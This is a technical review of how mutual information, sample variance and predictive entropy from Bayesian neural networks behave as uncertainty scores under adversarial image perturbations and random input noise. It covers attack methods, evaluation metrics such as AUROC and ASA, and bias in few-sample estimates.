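# Mutual information, variance and predictive entropy under adversarial perturbations and input noise

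## Bayesian neural networks, perturbed inputs and the flagging of predictions

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An ordinary classifier has one fixed set of weights and gives one list of class probabilities for each image, whereas a Bayesian network gives a list for each set of weights drawn from the distribution. A wide spread among these lists can indicate that a prediction is unreliable, because it means the prediction depends on which of several plausible sets of weights is used. Researchers measure the spread mainly by mutual information or by the variance of the sampled probabilities, and they compare both with a simpler quantity, the entropy of the averaged prediction. It remains unclear how well any of these measures identifies unreliable predictions once noise has degraded the input or an attacker has altered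 it.

An ordinary network's confidence gives little protection against adversarial perturbations. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels in images of handwritten digits by up to a quarter of their range, which leaves the digits legible to people. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

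### Prediction by sampling weights

Bayesian training starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights $w$ before any data. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

Here $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training labels, and $p(D)$ is the average of that probability over the whole prior. To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages over all possible networks, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability:

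$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. In practice one draws $T$ sets of weights, runs the input through the network once with each (a forward pass), and takes the mean:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t).$$

The network predicts the class with the highest mean probability. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, for a classifier of power-grid disturbances, that the mean converges to the predictive distribution as the number of draws grows.

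Suppose four draws give the digit "7" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.94 on one image, and 0.95, 0.10, 0.88 and 0.15 on another. The means are 0.94 and 0.52. On the second image, each draw gives a fairly confident prediction, but the predictions conflict. A smudged digit that is ambiguous under every draw could produce the same mean without this conflict. Mutual information and sample variance both rise with this kind of disagreement between draws.

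Sampling weights from the posterior is hard. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle moving through the space of weights, with forces determined by the posterior, and keeps some of its positions as samples. Given enough time, the samples follow the true posterior. In *Attacking Bayes*, which re-examines claims that Bayesian networks resist attack, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) call HMC the "gold standard" but say that in practice it is limited to a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference takes less computation. It searches a manageable family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The mean-field version gives each weight an independent bell curve with its own mean and width, which doubles the parameter count. Function-space variational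 inference does the same search over the functions that the weights produce instead of over the weights themselves.

Monte Carlo dropout is easy to implement. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units during training, and Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at prediction time, so that every forward pass runs a slightly different network. A deep ensemble is a handful of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Its inventors proposed it as a non-Bayesian method, though many researchers now treat each member as a rough posterior sample. Five members is common, according to Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. They also point out that dropout and the usual variational methods sample around a single solution, while ensemble members tend to reach distinct ones, which matters for any method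 based on disagreement. Whether that difference, or a more faithful posterior generally, helps under attack is a separate empirical question.

### Noise and attack

Random input noise does not depend on the network and is usually modelled by adding an independent Gaussian value to every pixel. An attacker chooses an adversarial perturbation $\eta$ to do the most damage within a budget $\epsilon$, which is commonly the most that any pixel may change. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budgets are 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

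An adversarial perturbation can have a much larger effect than noise of the same size per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why using a single linear unit, which computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, an attacker who moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, because every contribution has the same sign. Under zero-mean noise, the contributions cancel on average, so the expected shift is zero. If the weights are equal in magnitude and the noise has standard deviation $\epsilon$, a typical shift is $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, so on a 784-pixel MNIST image the attacker moves the sum about 28 times as far as noise does.

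The same reasoning yields the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For a network with weights $\theta$ and a loss $L$ that is high when the true class $y$ gets a low probability, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and takes one full step along its sign:

$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Real networks are only roughly linear, so one long step often misses. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

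$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The set $S$ contains the allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to its limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD became the standard test. FGSM is still used as a baseline because it takes little compute, but it is a weak attack, so resisting it alone is weak evidence that a defence works.

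### Attacking an average

These formulas assume one network with one loss, but a Bayesian network has a different loss for every draw of weights. The crudest adaptation draws one new set of weights at each step and follows that network's gradient. *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that this attack is weak because it follows a noisy version of the mean gradient. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, measured how much the noise weakens the attack on a Bayesian network trained on attacked images. The network classified 59.9% of clean photographs from the STL-10 collection correctly. With a budget of 0.07, the single-draw attack cut its accuracy to 21.1%. Averaging the gradient over many draws at each step cut it to 8.6%, and the network's apparent advantage over an ordinary network also trained on attacked images disappeared.

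Averaging gradients in this way raises the average of the losses. That is still the wrong target, because the network's answer depends on the averaged prediction. The two objectives look alike:

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(-\log p_t\big),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that draw $t$ gives to the true class. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, argue for the left-hand one. They worked with classifiers that average over noisy copies of the input instead of over weights, but the algebra is the same.

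Suppose three draws in a two-class problem assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 to the true class. The mean is 0.66, so the prediction is correct. Lowering the last probability to 0.001 raises the average loss by 0.77 but leaves the mean at 0.66. Lowering one of the 0.99 values to 0.40 raises the average loss by only 0.30, but it reduces the mean to 0.47 and flips the prediction. Maximizing the average loss therefore leads an attacker to the first change, which does not flip the prediction, because the log loss keeps growing as the probability from an already wrong draw approaches zero. The loss of the averaged prediction rises more under the second change.

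In practice the attacker estimates the average from a few samples at each step. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes this procedure for randomised classifiers in general, under the name Expectation over Transformation. Feng and colleagues used ten posterior samples per step and found no need for more.

Errors in attack code have led to published claims of robustness. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) proves that the gradient of the expected loss vanishes in a limit of abundant data, and reports Bayesian networks that FGSM and PGD failed to fool. Feng and colleagues examined the code and found that it averaged gradients instead of predictions, lost many gradients to numerical overflow, and applied the softmax (the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities) twice, which flattens the probabilities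 and weakens the attack. After these errors were fixed, the HMC network's accuracy on attacked MNIST digits fell from the reported 97.0% to 2.2%. The fixes were made together, so the drop does not isolate the effect of averaging gradients instead of predictions. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem, but it does not seem to describe networks trained on finite data.

### Three meanings of robust uncertainty

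Papers use "robust" in three different senses when describing uncertainty measures. In the detection sense, the score rises when someone has tampered with the input, so a high score reveals the tampering. In selective prediction, the system answers if the score is at or below a threshold and otherwise rejects the input, perhaps passing it to a person. This use requires only that wrong answers score higher than right ones, whatever caused the errors. Stability requires the score to stay the same when a small change to the input has left the answer correct.

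Detecting perturbed inputs conflicts with keeping uncertainty scores stable under perturbation. Suppose a network correctly classifies a clean image of a 7 with an uncertainty score of 0.05, and the system rejects predictions that score above 0.30. An attacker then perturbs the image, but the network still outputs "7". Any score above the threshold, such as 0.50, would reveal the tampering but make the system discard a correct answer, while any score below it, such as the original 0.05, would keep the answer but leave the tampering undetected.

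There is a good argument for stability in such a case. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no reason to respond to smaller changes. A security team that wants to know who is probing its system would still prefer to have the input flagged.

A failed attack, which leaves the answer correct, can receive a high uncertainty score without harming selective prediction, as long as wrong answers score higher. Selective prediction coincides with detection when every attack succeeds and every clean answer is right, because the altered inputs are then the ones answered wrongly. Many experiments come close to this condition, which is one reason the literature conflates the two tasks. An attack can also disrupt the uncertainty ranking without changing any predicted label. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting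 Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built one that makes correct predictions less confident and incorrect ones more confident.

### Measuring how well a score flags errors

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one. If two bad inputs score 0.6 and 0.2 and two good ones score 0.3 and 0.1, the bad input scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score unrelated to whether an input is bad gets 0.5, and one that ranks every pair backwards gets 0. The experimenter defines a bad input as an altered one for detection and as one the model gets wrong for selective prediction, so the same scores can give two different AUROCs.

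Selective accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the inputs that remain after the system rejects the most uncertain fraction $r$. The fraction retained, $1-r$, is the coverage, and the error rate on the retained inputs is the selective risk. In Galil and El-Yaniv's example, a ResNet18 image classifier is about 95% accurate on all the CIFAR-10 test images and about 99.5% accurate on the 80% in which it is most confident. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the mean selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. Average selective accuracy (ASA), which Feng and colleagues use, is the mean accuracy on retained inputs over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Apart from the spacing of the rates, ASA is one minus AURC.

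Interpreting an ASA requires knowing its limits. Suppose a test set is half clean and half attacked, and the model gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, so accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, which raises accuracy to 100% once half the images are rejected. An inverted detector rejects the clean images first, which lowers accuracy to 0% at the same rejection rate. With a random detector, accuracy stays at 50% throughout. Feng and colleagues treat the first half of each accuracy curve as a straight line. Accuracy with the perfect detector then averages 75% over the first half and 100% over the second, for an ASA of 87.5%. With the inverted detector, the averages are 25% and 0%, for an ASA of 12.5%.

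The true curves bend, because the number of retained images shrinks as rejection proceeds. At rejection rate $r$, up to one half, the perfect detector has kept all the right answers among a fraction $1-r$ of the images, so its accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$. At $r = 0.25$ that is 66.7%, where the straight line gives 75%. The exact ASA is

$$\int_0^{1/2}\frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1+\ln 2}{2} \approx 84.7\%.$$

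For the inverted detector the accuracy is $(0.5-r)/(1-r)$, and the same integration gives 15.3%.

| Detector | ASA, straight-line curves | ASA, exact | AURC, exact | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.5% | 84.7% | 15.3% | 1 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Inverted | 12.5% | 15.3% | 84.7% | 0 |

The correction is small but changes the interpretation of some results. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, half the images came from an unfamiliar dataset on which every answer was wrong, and the attack lowered the uncertainty of those images. Three CIFAR-10 networks scored between 15.2% and 15.3%. Compared with the exact floor, these scores indicate a completely inverted uncertainty ranking, whereas a floor of 12.5% makes the detector appear to retain some ability.

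An ASA can also exceed the supposed ceiling. A function-space variational network had an ASA of 88.5% on a mixture of clean and FGSM-attacked MNIST digits, but the average was raised by the 41.9% of attacked digits that the network still classified correctly. A high ASA can therefore result from a good uncertainty score or a weak attack, and only the accuracy on the attacked images distinguishes the two. ASA and AURC also depend on the proportion of attacked inputs. If one input in a thousand is attacked, even an inverted detector gets a high ASA. AUROC does not change with this proportion, but it does not measure how many errors get through at the threshold a system uses.

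## How entropy, mutual information and variance are computed

All three measures use the probability $p_{t,k}$ that posterior sample $t$ gives to class $k$, for $T$ samples and $K$ classes. Predictive entropy depends only on the mean probability $\bar p_k$ of each class, while mutual information and sample variance also depend on how much the samples' probabilities vary around these means.

### Splitting the entropy

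The entropy of a list of probabilities is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k .$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when every class is equally likely. Natural logarithms give entropy in units called nats, and the maximum for two classes is 0.693 nats. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the mean prediction, $H(\bar p)$. Expected entropy is the mean of the samples' own entropies, and mutual information $I$ is the difference between the two:

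$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}} .$$

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain mutual information as the amount one would learn about the weights, on average, from being told the true label. If all the sampled weights give the same prediction, the label gives no evidence for one set of weights over another, so mutual information is zero. It also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the individual predictions from their mean, so it is never negative.

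Researchers usually interpret expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data and would remain with any amount of training data. They interpret mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model and which more data could reduce. Gillis and Trappenberg call this interpretation a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind of uncertainty depending on the class of models and the input features.

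Two posterior samples and two classes are enough to show how the measures differ. Entropies are in nats, and the variance is averaged over the two classes.

| The two predictions | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/0.5 and 0.5/0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95/0.05 and 0.05/0.95 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 | 0.2025 |
| 0.99/0.01 and 0.99/0.01, both for the wrong class | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

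Predictive entropy is the same for the first two inputs, although the samples agree on the first and disagree on the second. Mutual information and variance differ between these two inputs. On the third input, the samples agree on a wrong answer, and all three measures are at or near zero.

### The ceiling on mutual information

Expected entropy cannot be negative, so mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. A perturbation that reduces predictive entropy to zero therefore also reduces mutual information to zero, however good the posterior is. Smith and Gal point out that ordinary label attacks tend to lower predictive entropy because they raise the probability of a wrong class towards one.

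The bound also means that predictive entropy flags every input that mutual information flags at the same threshold. Mutual information may raise fewer false alarms, however, because it leaves out inputs that are merely ambiguous, such as the first one in the table.

The ceiling is lower still when there are few samples and the mean prediction is confident. Suppose five samples give the second of two classes an average probability of 0.002. Mutual information is largest when one sample gives that class a probability of 0.01 and the other four give it zero. Predictive entropy is then 0.0144 and expected entropy is 0.0112, so mutual information is 0.0032, or 22% of predictive entropy. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) derive this boundary for any number of samples, with a proof for two classes and a conjecture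 for more. Close to certainty, expected entropy must exceed mutual information, and mutual information's share of predictive entropy shrinks towards zero as confidence grows.

This affects large networks even without an attacker, because larger networks tend to be more confident. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million weights on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. As the networks grew, mutual information fell to about 20% of predictive entropy. Adding ensemble members raised that percentage, though part of the rise comes from an estimation bias that shrinks with more samples. They regard the boundary as one of several causes of the decline.

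### From variance to mutual information

The sample variance of class $k$ is

$$V_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(p_{t,k}-\bar p_k\big)^2 ,$$

and papers report either its average or its sum over the classes. Variance has a decomposition of its own. For each class,

$$\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,k}(1-p_{t,k}) + V_k ,$$

where the left side is the total variance of a yes-or-no label for that class. In the second row of the table this reads 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025. It follows that $V_k$ cannot exceed $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$, so a confident mean erases variance just as it erases mutual information.

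Early work on detecting attacks used variance without much justification. Smith and Gal supplied one by writing mutual information as

$$I = \sum_k \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,k}\log p_{t,k} - \bar p_k \log \bar p_k\Big)$$

and replacing each logarithm $\log p$ with $p-1$, the first term of its Taylor series around $p=1$. The linear terms cancel, and what remains is $\sum_k V_k$, the summed variance. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, relied on this result when they built a detector that adjusts its random sampling of hidden units to minimise uncertainty. Minimising mutual information directly is a difficult non-convex problem, so they minimised the summed variance instead.

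The substitution is accurate only for probabilities near one. At $p = 0.01$ the logarithm is $-4.6$, while $p-1$ is $-0.99$. Expanding the entropy around the mean prediction avoids this problem:

$$H(p_t) \approx H(\bar p) - \sum_k (1+\log \bar p_k)(p_{t,k}-\bar p_k) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(p_{t,k}-\bar p_k)^2}{\bar p_k}.$$

When one averages over the samples, the middle term vanishes, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Subtracting the result from $H(\bar p)$ gives

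$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\frac{V_k}{\bar p_k}.$$

Dividing by the mean probability gives rare classes more weight. For two classes, the formula becomes $V/\big(2\bar p(1-\bar p)\big)$. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, credit this version to David MacKay (1992). They prove that the general form is the leading term of mutual information as the training set grows, if the true model is among those considered and some smoothness conditions hold. In that limit, mutual information falls in inverse proportion to the number of training examples.

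The weighting can reverse the ranking of two inputs. Suppose two samples give the second class probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56 on input A, and 0.01 and 0.05 on input B.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.135 |
| Mutual information, exact | 0.0072 | 0.0075 |
| Half the sum of variance over mean | 0.0072 | 0.0069 |
| Summed variance | 0.0072 | 0.0008 |

B has slightly higher mutual information than A, but A has nine times the variance of B. In B, the sampled probabilities of an unlikely class differ by a factor of five, which adds a lot to mutual information but little to variance. If an attack divided both of B's small probabilities by ten, its mutual information would fall about tenfold and its variance a hundredfold. Variance is therefore a good substitute for mutual information when the mean prediction is uncertain, but a poor one when it is confident.

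Variance and mutual information can also diverge when a network predicts a number instead of a class. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), variance loosely tracks mutual information if each sample's predictive distribution is close to a bell curve of roughly constant width, but not if the distribution has several peaks or heavy tails.

### Uncertainty class by class

Because the approximation is a sum over classes, it can show which classes the samples disagree about. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, define the contribution of class $k$ as

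$$C_k = \frac{V_k}{2\,\bar p_k}.$$

On input B, the rare class accounts for 97% of the total. Raw variance would split the total evenly, since both classes in a two-class problem have the same variance. With more classes, a rare class can contribute almost nothing to the total raw variance. A class with a mean probability of 0.01 has a variance of at most 0.0099, while its $C_k$ can reach 0.495.

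Mutual information also splits exactly into class terms, the averages of $p_{t,k}\log(p_{t,k}/\bar p_k)$, but these shrink to zero for rare classes. Toure and Stephens prefer $C_k$ for that reason and accept an approximation error, which is largest when one sample dissents sharply from the rest. Suppose one sample in ten gives a class a probability of 0.5 and the others give it zero. Then $C_k$ is 0.225, about twice the exact term of 0.115. To catch such cases they compare the next term of the expansion with $C_k$ itself:

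$$\rho_k = \frac{|m_{3,k}|}{3\,\bar p_k V_k},$$

where $m_{3,k}$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. They treat values above 0.3 as a warning, and the lone dissenter scores 2.7.

Toure and Stephens tested the scores on retinal photographs, which a Bayesian network sorted into four grades of diabetic eye disease using 30 posterior samples. On 7,948 test images, the sum of the $C_k$ ranked inputs almost exactly as mutual information did, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The network then referred its most uncertain cases to a doctor, and they measured the fraction of the retained severe cases that it had classified as safe. Averaged over all coverages, this miss rate was 0.285 when the larger $C_k$ of the two severe grades decided the referrals, 0.436 with mutual information, 0.604 with predictive entropy and 0.650 with the summed raw variance of the severe grades. Most of the advantage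 over mutual information came from scoring only the severe grades. The advantage also depended on the posterior, since with Monte Carlo dropout the $C_k$ score and mutual information were nearly tied, at 0.419 and 0.425.

### Estimates from few samples

The formulas above describe only the $T$ samples drawn, but one usually wants the mutual information of the whole posterior, which small samples underestimate. Suppose half of the weight draws predict 0.95/0.05 and half predict 0.05/0.95, so the true mutual information is 0.495. With two draws, the estimate is zero if they agree and 0.495 if they disagree. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.247. With five draws, the average rises to 0.405.

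Expected entropy is a plain average and has no bias, so the whole shortfall comes from predictive entropy. The mean of a few samples is by chance more lopsided than the true mean $p_\infty$, and because entropy is a concave function, this lowers its average. Christensen and colleagues show that the shortfall is exactly the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the sample mean from the true one:

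$$I_\infty - \mathbb{E}[\hat I_T] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_T \,\|\, p_\infty)\big] \ge 0 .$$

Applying the expansion around the mean to the right-hand side gives roughly $I_\infty/T$, so an estimate from $T$ samples averages about $(T-1)/T$ of the true value. Sample variance with a divisor of $T$ falls short by exactly that factor, and dividing by $T-1$ instead removes the bias. No constant factor does the same for mutual information. Christensen and colleagues use the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each sample left out in turn and extrapolates:

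$$\hat I_{\mathrm{JK}} = T\hat I_T - \frac{T-1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat I_{-i} .$$

The correction takes no extra forward passes. In the example with two draws, it doubles each estimate, which makes their average correct at 0.495. But the individual estimates become 0 and 0.989, and the second exceeds 0.693, the maximum mutual information for two classes. The correction therefore suits averages over many inputs better than the score of a single input. Christensen and colleagues also warn that it can leave some bias when predictions are close to certain.

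If the bias shrank every score by the same factor, the ranking of inputs, and therefore the AUROC, would not change. However, a fixed threshold chosen with 50 samples would let too many inputs through in a system that draws five. Random error does more harm to the ranking, since with two draws half of the strongly disputed inputs in the example score zero. Mutual information also cannot exceed the logarithm of $T$ or of $K$, whichever is smaller. Five samples on a 100-class problem therefore allow at most 1.61 nats, while predictive entropy can reach 4.61.

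Deep ensembles may also fall short because all their members see the same training set. Jain and Bates retrained ensembles on randomly reweighted versions of the data to measure what this leaves out. In their tests, most of the mutual information came from the randomness of training, including the order of the data and the starting weights. They suggest that this explains why ensembles work well.

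### Conflict and ignorance

Researchers disagree about whether mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out properties that a measure of ignorance should have and argue that mutual information lacks several of them. Their main example has two classes. A learner who knows nothing might consider every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible for the first class, which gives a mutual information of 0.193 nats. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats for a learner who is sure that the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1 but cannot tell which, even though this learner has ruled out every value in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses rather than ignorance.

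Their second objection is that mutual information changes when a set of predictions moves along the scale without changing width. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same under such a shift. Mutual information is 0.027 nats for predictions spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.030 nats when the range is 0.45 to 0.85. (Wimmer and colleagues print a larger gap, but direct integration gives these values.) Inputs A and B show how large the effect can become near the end of the scale.

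A third objection, that spreading the predictions more widely around the same mean can lower mutual information, fails under their own definition of such a spread, which is adding zero-mean noise to each prediction. Because entropy is strictly concave, this noise lowers expected entropy. It leaves the mean prediction and hence predictive entropy unchanged, so mutual information must rise. Their example moves the mean from 0.70 to 0.50, so it does not test the property. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) and Toure and Stephens nevertheless repeat the objection.

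In the main example, adding noise of this kind can turn the know-nothing distribution into the either-0-or-1 distribution. A measure that always rises with spread must therefore be higher for the second distribution, so it cannot be at its maximum for the first. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) raises the question of whether the know-nothing distribution should carry more epistemic uncertainty. It derives mutual information as a generalised variance, the expected divergence of the individual predictions from their mean. On that view, it is unsurprising that mutual information peaks where the predictions are furthest apart.

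The objection about position is sound. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes to meet it by computing variance separately for each class, which gives a measure that does not change when predictions shift. But Toure and Stephens reply that sensitivity to position is what keeps disagreement about rare classes from disappearing. Variance also fails to resolve the main example, because it is lower for the know-nothing distribution (0.083) than for the other (0.25).

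Wimmer and colleagues also report experiments, which are harder to dismiss. They trained ensembles of ten networks on between 1% and 100% of the available data. Mutual information was low even with little data and poor accuracy, when epistemic uncertainty should have been greatest. Expected entropy often started high and fell as data was added, although the images were no less ambiguous. When they reduced the images to 3×3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply and expected entropy rose, but mutual information barely changed. They also tested a Laplace approximation, which draws samples from a bell curve fitted around one trained network. When networks trained on rectangles were shown random polygons, the Laplace approximation gave an increase almost only in mutual information, while a deep ensemble gave an increase in both parts. How much uncertainty counts as epistemic thus depends heavily on how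 the samples are obtained.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, accept much of this criticism and explain why mutual information remains useful. People usually want to know how much predictive entropy would fall with unlimited further data. Mutual information only estimates that drop, and the estimate can be far off. But it does measure how much information the next label is expected to provide about the weights, so it is a reasonable guide to which data to collect.

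They also argue that the right measure of uncertainty depends on the decision being made, and is the expected loss of the best available choice. Squared error leads to variance and logarithmic loss to entropy. If the loss simply counts wrong answers, the best choice is the most probable class, and the expected loss is $1-\max_k \bar p_k$, which turns the maximum softmax probability into an uncertainty score. If a network's predicted probabilities matched its actual error rates, rejecting the inputs with the lowest top mean probability would therefore be the best way to catch mistakes, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

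### The baseline without perturbation

Results on ordinary test images agree with that argument. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) compared the scores on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used a deep ensemble of four networks and a less resource-intensive ensemble of their own design. The second ensemble starts from a single pretrained network, factors each weight matrix into fixed directions and adjustable strengths (its singular values), and trains a separate set of strengths for each member.

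The maximum softmax probability detected errors better than mutual information did, with an AURC of 0.028 for both ensembles against 0.034 and 0.035. After the most uncertain 20% of images were rejected, the deep ensemble's accuracy on the rest was 94.2% using maximum softmax probability and 92.4% using mutual information. Turkoglu and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguity, which causes some of the errors but is subtracted out when mutual information is computed.

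They add that mutual information becomes the more informative score for out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs from a different source than the training data. Their figures, which come from a single run, only partly support this. With CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar inputs, mutual information had a slightly higher AUROC than predictive entropy for the deep ensemble and a lower one for the singular value ensemble. At a threshold that detected 95% of the target class, predictive entropy gave fewer false positives for both ensembles. Mutual information rose by a larger factor than predictive entropy on unfamiliar inputs (3.2 against 2.8 for the deep ensemble), but a larger ratio of averages does not necessarily mean that the scores of the two groups overlap less.

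Toure and Stephens provide stronger evidence in favour of mutual information, from five repeated runs on two tasks. In one, a network trained on FashionMNIST had to recognise Japanese handwritten characters as unfamiliar. In the other, a network trained to predict deaths among intensive-care patients had to recognise the records of newborns as unfamiliar.

| Unfamiliar-input test (AUROC) | Maximum softmax | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Summed variance |
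|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, then Japanese characters (Toure and Stephens) | 0.665 | – | 0.724 | 0.710 |
| Intensive care, then newborns (Toure and Stephens) | 0.688 | – | 0.802 | 0.778 |
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10, deep ensemble (Turkoglu and colleagues) | – | 0.819 | 0.825 | – |
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10, singular value ensemble (Turkoglu and colleagues) | – | 0.839 | 0.827 | – |

The large advantages in the table are over the maximum softmax probability, and the comparisons with predictive entropy are close. Christensen and colleagues left three classes out of training and used them as the unfamiliar inputs, and expected entropy often detected them better than mutual information did. Expected entropy is supposed to measure only the ambiguity of the data, so this suggests that the two parts do not separate cleanly in practice. Without noise or attacks, mutual information is the weaker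 score for detecting ordinary errors in the CIFAR-100 test, and its advantage on unfamiliar inputs varies with the model and the data.

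## What random input noise does to each measure

A Bayesian network samples many sets of weights for each prediction and applies them all to the same noisy image. Noise therefore increases disagreement among the sampled networks only to the extent that they respond to it differently. Their responses depend on their input gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the output.

### Shared and separate movement

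With two classes, a single number describes each sampled prediction: the log-odds $m_t = \log\big(p_t/(1-p_t)\big)$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the true class. It equals the difference between the network's two logits, the raw outputs that go into the softmax. If $g_t$ is the gradient of $m_t$ with respect to the pixels, small noise $\delta$ shifts the log-odds by

$$m_t(x+\delta) - m_t(x) \approx g_t\cdot\delta .$$

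Where the gradients agree, all the samples move together. Where they differ, the samples move apart. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel, the expected variance of the log-odds across samples rises by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert g_t-\bar g\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. If all the gradients have length $G$ and every pair has cosine similarity $\rho$, the increase is $\sigma^2G^2(1-\rho)(T-1)/T$. With many samples, a fraction $\rho$ of the noise's effect is shared movement and the remaining $1-\rho$ is disagreement. At a similarity of 0.9, only a tenth of the effect is disagreement.

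The table shows how the three measures change for two samples with log-odds of 3.5 and 4.5. In the second row, noise lowers both log-odds by 4. In the third row, it lowers only the first.

| Log-odds | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 and 4.5 (no noise) | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.0022 | 0.0001 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 (shared shift) | 0.693 | 0.663 | 0.0303 | 0.0150 |
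| −0.5 and 4.5 (one sample shifts) | 0.624 | 0.362 | 0.2627 | 0.0935 |

The shared shift raises predictive entropy by 0.59 nats, and 95% of that increase comes from expected entropy. When only one sample moves, predictive entropy rises nearly as much, but about half of the increase comes from mutual information.

Mutual information also rises about 14-fold under the shared shift, and variance about 180-fold, although the log-odds are no further apart than before. This happens because the softmax is steepest near a probability of one half. If the log-odds have a small variance $v$ across samples, then approximately

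$$V \approx \big[\bar p(1-\bar p)\big]^2 v \qquad\text{and}\qquad I \approx \tfrac12\,\bar p(1-\bar p)\,v .$$

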